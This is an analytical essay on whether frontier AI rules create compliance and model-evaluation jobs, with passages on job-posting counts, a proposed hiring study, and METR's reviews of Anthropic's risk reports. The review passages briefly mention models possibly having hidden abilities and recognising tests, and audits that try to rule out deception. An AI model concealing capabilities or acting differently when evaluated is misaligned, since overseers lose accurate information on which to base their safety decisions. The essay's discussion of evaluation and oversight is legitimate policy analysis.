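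Automatic searches can also be badly wrong. A week after the Sarbanes-Oxley count, API Evangelist's *Forty-Four Percent Of Job Postings Said Workday And The Word Was Ours* (2026) described an error in Lane's keyword search, which had found the name of the software company Workday in 44% of postings. The Sarbanes-Oxley count may not have the same fault, but a researcher should read a sample of the matches before trusting any such number.

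Even a perfect count of this kind would be the wrong measure for frontier rules, because it counts companies rather than jobs, and the EU's testing duties were meant for only 5 to 15 companies. If each of those developers hired 50 people and named the AI Act in every advertisement, the count for the Act would be at most 15, compared with 518 for Sarbanes-Oxley.

### The European count

Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* describes how the compliance consultancy Axipro collected 3,519 AI-related job advertisements from LinkedIn in eight EU countries over 30 days in mid-2026. Axipro classed 3,004 as jobs building AI systems and 446 as governance jobs, a category that includes compliance, risk and checking that models work properly. Fewer than three in ten of the governance advertisements named the AI Act.

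*Europe's scale-ups are raising and hiring to build AI* reports that 71.5% of the advertisements did not name the AI Act, which leaves about 127 that did. Very few of those can have come from frontier developers. Most of the Act applies to ordinary businesses that build or use AI, and its strictest rules for them, on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, start in December 2027. Axipro's count would include advertisements from a bank preparing for those rules, even though the bank has no frontier model to test.

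Anthropic's first advertisement for a compliance officer in Dublin appeared on 12 June. Axipro collected its data from 1 June to 1 July, so this may be one of the 446 advertisements in its study. The study excluded Britain, so Google DeepMind's London vacancies are not among them. Axipro also searched only in English, which Vanta says undercounts governance posts.

Vanta thinks companies may be creating governance roles because their peers have them, without working out what the law requires. That is possible, but the Irish figures suggest another explanation. Ireland had the most governance posts relative to building posts, at one for every 3.5, yet only 14.6% of its governance advertisements named the Act, the lowest share in the study, compared with 45% in Italy. Many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin and have established compliance departments, so they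 may see no need to name the laws those departments handle in an advertisement. Under either explanation, the fact that an advertisement doesn't name the Act is poor evidence that the job is unrelated to it.

Axipro sells compliance advice and Vanta sells compliance software, so both gain if companies believe they have too few governance staff. A more basic limit is that the study covers a single month, with no earlier count to show whether governance hiring rose when the law took effect.

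### Growth in AI safety jobs

LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, told a conference that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). Without a starting number, that could mean a rise from 100 vacancies to 191 or from 10,000 to 19,100.

The label is also broad. InternetUA's examples of AI safety jobs include a Google strategist on child and family safety and an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules on child protection. These jobs resemble the moderation work that social media companies have done for years. If the number of child-safety jobs doubled, LinkedIn's figure would rise without any new hires to test models for dangerous capabilities.

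Some of the 91% simply reflects the growth of the AI industry. In the United States, postings that require AI skills rose by 66% in 2025, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*, reported a similar rate of about 65% a year for postings that ask for AI literacy. If AI vacancies as a whole grew by 66% while AI safety vacancies grew by 91%, the share of AI vacancies that concern safety rose by only

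1.91 ÷ 1.66 − 1 = 0.15, or 15%.

LinkedIn also says that US postings for AI jobs have roughly doubled since 2023, growing about 26% a year. Measured against that growth, the share rose by about 52%. These sources cover different places, periods and kinds of job, so the calculation only shows how much the answer depends on the baseline.

Even growth well above the baseline would not indicate that the law caused it. According to LinkedIn, vacancies for forward-deployed AI experts, who install AI in customers' systems, rose by 226% over the same year, although no safety law requires companies to employ them.

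Axios' *Help wanted* made a much narrower count and found 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models. Many were for enforcement analysts, who specialise in threats such as nuclear weapons, explosives, scams and cybercrime. The work is mostly catching dangerous users and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, is not coding. Anthropic told Axios that it also hires such experts to stress-test models before release, so an unknown share of the 32 openings overlaps with evaluation.

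Axios attributes this kind of hiring to more powerful models and says companies are leading on safeguards partly because there is no coherent regulatory regime. That somewhat understates the rules' role, since Anthropic was already subject to both SB 53 and the AI Act. But neither law requires a company to employ a nuclear misuse analyst, and Anthropic would have strong reasons to want one anyway. There is also no earlier count of openings for comparison, and Anthropic says it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, so the 32 openings could be expansion or fairly normal turnover.

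Job boards' own categories can overstate compliance hiring because they can include unrelated jobs. Inference Jobs' *AI Compliance Jobs* advertised 1,750 vacancies, including a robotics research internship and a job selling Anthropic's products to German businesses.

### Vacancies that nobody fills

Job postings don't always lead to hiring. Axipro's founder, Ali Hayat, calls them "the most honest signal a company sends", but advertising a job with no intention of filling it costs less than hiring someone. A company can also leave a post open for months, give it to someone it already employs, or withdraw it when budgets tighten. Burleigh (2026) reported in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* that US employers had 7.08 million openings in August 2026, while the number of people hired each month was near its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic.

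Rules can create a need for staff without the posts being filled, even at the EU's own regulator. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had yet to hire a head for its AI safety unit. The law had created the need for that post, and the budget had been approved.

Vacancy counts can also understate hiring. Anthropic expected its compliance officer to build a small team, so one advertisement may eventually lead to several jobs. A developer may also recruit a specialist privately, without advertising the job.

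### Laws that name a post or require an audit

Older laws have had much more visible effects on employment, partly because of how legislators wrote them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, as well as companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. They must give the officer's contact details to the national regulator, so regulators can count the appointments. The count would still exceed the number of new jobs, because the officer can be an existing employee with other duties or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one.

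Orrick's *Navigating Global AI Compliance* (2025) notes that AI regulations, unlike privacy law, do not define specific officer roles, so companies have to assign and document responsibilities themselves. The EU Code comes closest, suggesting but not requiring a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit. New York asks only for named contacts, and SB 53 does not name any post.

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley creates work by requiring public companies to review and report on their internal controls, the routine checks that keep their accounts accurate, and requiring the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Haskell & White's *The Dreaded 404* calls section 404 by far the most expensive part of the law for companies and the largest source of work for accounting firms.

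The New York Sun's *Sarbanes-Oxley a Boon for Auditors* reported that 11 outside auditors were examining the books of Micros Systems, a restaurant-software maker, while 10 consultants from another firm examined its controls. The company expected to spend up to $4 million over two years, almost three times its first estimate and equal to 12% of a year's profit.

Reports from the time describe the same pressure across the profession:

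- In 2004, the research company AMR predicted that public companies would spend $1.8 billion that year on outside services for Sarbanes-Oxley, according to eWeek's *At Your Service* (2004).
- The largest accounting firms were so busy by early 2005 that they were passing work to smaller ones, and hiring was up at both the firms and their clients, according to Mendoza College's *New tax laws have accounting firms booming* (2005).
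- Average audit fees rose by 271% between 2001 and 2006 at companies with under $1 billion in revenue, according to a study by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

These are press reports, a forecast and a law firm's study, not official employment statistics, and money spent is only a rough guide to jobs because an auditor can charge more per hour without hiring anyone. Accounting firm executives told the San Fernando Valley Business Journal that they had raised the proportion of their staff on Sarbanes-Oxley work by about a third, through both new hires and reorganisation. The law also followed a series of corporate scandals, which would have made investors demand more careful audits even without it.

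Even so, the evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley created jobs is far better than the evidence for frontier AI rules, largely because Sarbanes-Oxley covered many more companies. According to Haskell & White, about 3,500 companies had to comply with section 404 in the first year, and some 12,500 smaller ones were to follow. If 15 frontier developers each brought in 21 outsiders, as Micros did, the total would be 315 people, too few to show up in national employment figures.

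The wording of the rules also matters. *What the Trend Reports Found in the Regulatory Layer* (Lane, 2026), a study of what companies in 14 markets publish for other companies' software to use, repeatedly finds that "a mandate produces what it names". According to the study, the AI Act named documentation and oversight. The study did not look at employment, but the principle fits the frontier rules reasonably well, since they name frameworks, reports and tests and let companies decide who will produce them.

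The closest match to section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley is the Illinois audit requirement, which starts in 2028. The EU Code's requirement for outside evaluators has a similar purpose, but it exempts developers that cannot find any. Sarbanes-Oxley had no such exemption for companies that could not find accountants. It also increased the need for senior staff by requiring audit firms to rotate the lead partner on each client every five years. The Journal of Accountancy said this rule forced small and midsize firms to plan their growth carefully.

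### A study that could settle the matter

A researcher could learn much more by following the same companies over several years. The study would record every vacancy at three groups of employers: developers that have signed the EU Code, developers that have covered models but have not signed it, and fast-growing AI companies that build products on other firms' models and so have none of these duties.

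Companies without covered models better show what would have happened with no frontier rules, although ordinary AI regulation affects them as well. Comparing only companies that signed the Code with those that didn't would be misleading, because the AI Act also binds non-signatories such as Meta. A difference between Meta and Google would therefore show the effect of the Code, not the law. Companies also choose whether to sign, and those that do may already have had larger compliance departments.

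The study should cover job advertisements from early 2024 onward, using archived careers pages for the older ones, to include well over a year of data from before the EU duties began. It should check current vacancies weekly. MobiusEngine's *What job postings say about work* (2026) reports that half of new US postings are gone by day 28, so a quarterly check would miss a large share of them.

Two people would then sort the vacancies into compliance, evaluation research and other work, without seeing the employer, the date or the name of any law. They would sort by duties because titles alone don't distinguish the two kinds of "testing" that developers advertise.

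The calculation compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that compliance posts rise from 10 to 25 per 1,000 vacancies at developers with covered models, and from 10 to 15 at the companies without them. The estimated effect of the rules is

(25 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 10 per 1,000 vacancies.

If the developers advertised 4,000 posts in that year, the rules would account for about 40 of them. If evaluation research posts rose by 12 per 1,000 in both groups, the same subtraction would give zero, and the rules would appear to have created compliance jobs but no research jobs. All these numbers are invented.

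Chance is a smaller problem for the whole group than for any one company. In this example, the developers would have advertised about 60 compliance posts without the rules, and the number would usually fall between 45 and 75. They advertised 100, well above that range. A single company that would normally advertise 4 posts could easily reach 7 by luck. Companies also tend to recruit whole teams at once, which makes the real variation larger, so the researcher should repeat the calculation for dates on which no law changed. If a random week in 2024 produces an "effect" of 40 jobs, the result for the real dates is little evidence that the rules caused the hiring.

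The most useful dates for measuring the rules' effect on hiring are 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began, and 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The start of EU enforcement in August 2026 is less useful because it came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and no statistical method could cleanly separate their effects. Companies prepare in advance, so the researcher should look for a rise in hiring from the day each law or code became final as well as from the day it applied.

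Different explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The rules created compliance jobs | Compliance posts rise around the legal dates at developers with covered models, but not at companies without them |
| The rules created evaluation jobs too | Evaluation posts rise in the same way, most of all at developers that had tested little before |
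| More capable models created the jobs | Evaluation posts rise before major releases, whenever these happen, and compliance posts rise less |
| Incidents created the jobs | Security and monitoring posts rise after July 2026, most of all at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Customers created the jobs | Compliance posts rise just as fast at companies without covered models |
| Companies renamed existing work | Compliance titles increase while similar evaluation titles decrease, with little change in the total |

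Several of these could be true at once, and the pattern might differ between companies. The researcher could use public career profiles to check whether somebody took each advertised job and whether they came from outside the company. Confidential interviews with hiring managers would help establish whether they would have opened the job without the law, which is the hardest part to determine. Managers may misremember or want to please a regulator, but they know things that the advertisements don't include.

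If Congress overrode the state laws, developers' response would be another test of how much hiring those laws have caused. If developers then cut the jobs that dealt with California and New York, the state laws had probably been sustaining them. The EU rules or the companies' own needs might be enough to sustain any jobs that remained.

New York's act adds so little to SB 53 that developers' hiring may not visibly change when the act starts in January 2027. The Illinois audit duty, which starts in January 2028, is more likely to have a visible effect on hiring because it requires outside labour. A researcher who begins tracking audit firms and evaluation organisations now would have a full year of data from before the duty starts.

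## Whether compliance work helps or displaces evaluation research

Even if frontier AI rules have created few jobs, they could change the work of people who already evaluate models. Evaluators who prepare filings have less time to invent better tests. But those filings may also be the reason a company pays for testing at all. Three disputes in autumn 2026 give some evidence about which effect is stronger, though none centered on a frontier AI law.

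### The case that the rules strengthen research

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that outside scrutiny helps research. Audits could delay risky models, giving safety researchers more time, and an auditor could spend its profits on better methods. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

A legal duty would make an auditor's income more reliable than voluntary contracts do. But a company can comply by funding only the tests its next report needs, which leaves long-term work on methods unfunded. The law also doesn't require a company to keep any particular team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team. On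 either account, OpenAI could still run every test the EU Code requires.

The Code also gives evaluators at least 20 business days before a release for most risks and methods, while California and New York set no minimum. Evaluators will probably spend most of that time testing the new model, and any method that takes a year to develop must be ready before they start.

Outside reviewers can help because a company's own auditors may be too lenient. Apollo suggests that internal auditors may show "anticipatory obedience" or avoid findings that would slow their colleagues down. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers can substantially influence when outsiders assess them and what those outsiders examine and publish. A legal duty to give outsiders access improves on voluntary access only if it limits that influence.

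The Code's state-of-the-art standard supports research most directly, because it rises as methods improve. Better methods are needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit and considers the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

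A weakness of the standard is that a company must use the best methods but can let others pay to invent them. It could wait for a university or nonprofit to publish a better test and then adopt it. Waiting works only until the company's model solves every published test.

### The case that the rules displace research

Frequent assessments can displace work on better evaluation methods, which is why Anthropic made them less frequent in its voluntary policy in 2024. A law that required too many reports could have the same effect, and a company could not change the law as it can its own policy.

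How much time evaluators lose depends on what they would have done without the law. Suppose a developer has ten evaluators who each work 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total. On the earlier estimate, two full EU assessments take 480 of those days. Assume filings and regulators' questions take another 200.

| What the law adds to the evaluators' work | Days a year | Share of the team's time |
|---|---|---|
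| All the tests and all the paperwork | 680 | 31% |
| Only the paperwork, because the company would have run the tests anyway | 200 | 9% |
| A quarter of the paperwork, because a technical writer does the rest | 50 | 2% |

Displacement is therefore most likely at a developer that has a small team, did little testing before the law and hires nobody to handle the documents. It could try to recruit more evaluators, but they are scarce. A technical writer or compliance officer is easier to find and can take over some of the evaluators' work, which leaves them more time for research. Evaluators would still have to help answer some of a regulator's questions.

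These figures are invented because there seems to be no survey, interview study or paper in which frontier evaluators say how they divide their time between research, routine testing and filings. The closest substitute is a list of what an organisation produces. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of companies' risk assessments and the open-source release of a software platform. The list shows that METR does both kinds of work, but not how many hours each took. A developer could learn more by asking its evaluators to log their hours in the weeks before and after a Model Report is due.

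The rules could also distort which tests evaluators choose. For example, a manager preparing for a regulator might prefer a set of 500 biology questions to a week of watching a model explore a copy of a hospital network, even if the network test reveals more. The questions produce a score that anyone can check, while two experts may interpret the notes from the network test differently. Apollo lists "overfitting to audits" among the limits of auditing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Both support audits, which makes their warnings more credible.

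The EU Code partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing and evidence that results apply outside the test. California's law lets developers choose their method, so the temptation is greater there. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking those the company picked.

Lawyers may discourage frank findings because a regulator or a court could read them later. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of reassuring the public too much. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careful lawyer has a reason to keep an evaluator's doubts in the text. The danger is greater for findings that no law requires a company to mention, because the safest legal advice is often to delete them.

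Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is evidence that a company can be frank while SB 53 applies to it. The report includes sections on the possibility that Anthropic's models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports. He writes that Anthropic revealed some alarming information that it "did not have to disclose", though he can't rule out that it left out the worst. But Anthropic's report was voluntary, and a company might be more guarded in a report that a regulator demanded.

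### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report than in the public one about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

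The difference matters because Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

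No frontier AI law required the Risk Report or METR's review. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to the report, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and METR accepted the report's overall conclusion about risk. The law also doesn't include faster AI research among the catastrophic risks it names. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will still need to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

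The review supports the argument for outside readers, because METR noticed that the public sentence was firmer than the private one, and the public could not have. It does not show why the wording differed. A lawyer may have wanted the firmer version, or an editor may have wanted a shorter sentence.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also criticised Anthropic's argument in the previous report, from February, for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. The timing is consistent with METR's review having led Anthropic to improve its methods, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

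Checking Anthropic's claims also produced new research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's wider assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or

2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days = about 138 person-days.

That is a little over half the estimate for one full EU assessment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so the work earned no profit of the kind Apollo hopes will fund research.

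Other researchers can't fully build on the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, the obstacle was secrecy about research rather than fear of a regulator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review in October, drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, although it could have vetoed the whole text. METR could learn more from its deeper access in the acceleration assessment, but that access also meant Anthropic had more information to withhold.

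Anthropic was more direct in a document that the law does require, its filing to sell shares to the public. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote there in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its models had improved since August, and METR had published its findings by the second filing, so securities law can't be the whole explanation. Still, the filings are evidence against the simple claim that legal liability makes companies say less.

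### The resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October, had one of the jobs that frontier rules make more important. He led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years.

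Robinson explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is necessary. He wants AI companies to plan slowly and carefully and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

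Some of Robinson's later reports probably helped OpenAI meet its duties in California and the EU. But his published complaint is about the speed of launches, not those duties or the time he spent on documents, so his resignation is poor evidence that compliance displaces research. It is better evidence that a company can publish safety reports for every launch without satisfying the person who writes them. According to The News International's summary, he sees the problem as one of culture, not a missing rule.

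Robinson's remedy would probably mean more compliance work, since nuclear plants depend on written procedures and inspections, but it would also give evaluators more time before a release. Robinson's criticism is one person's judgement of one company, and there is some evidence against it. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, so test results could still stop a release.

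### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had shared.

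The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

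Neither side mentions a frontier AI law in its account, and OpenAI appears to have invited METR voluntarily. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not obviously cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable confidentiality rule or punished candour. The three researchers fear that the way the company communicated about the dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. The company named METR as one of its embedded assessors the following month, so it has not shut METR out. But an embedded assessor learns much less if staff are afraid to talk. A clear written rule on what they may share would help, and writing it is compliance work that would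 directly benefit research.
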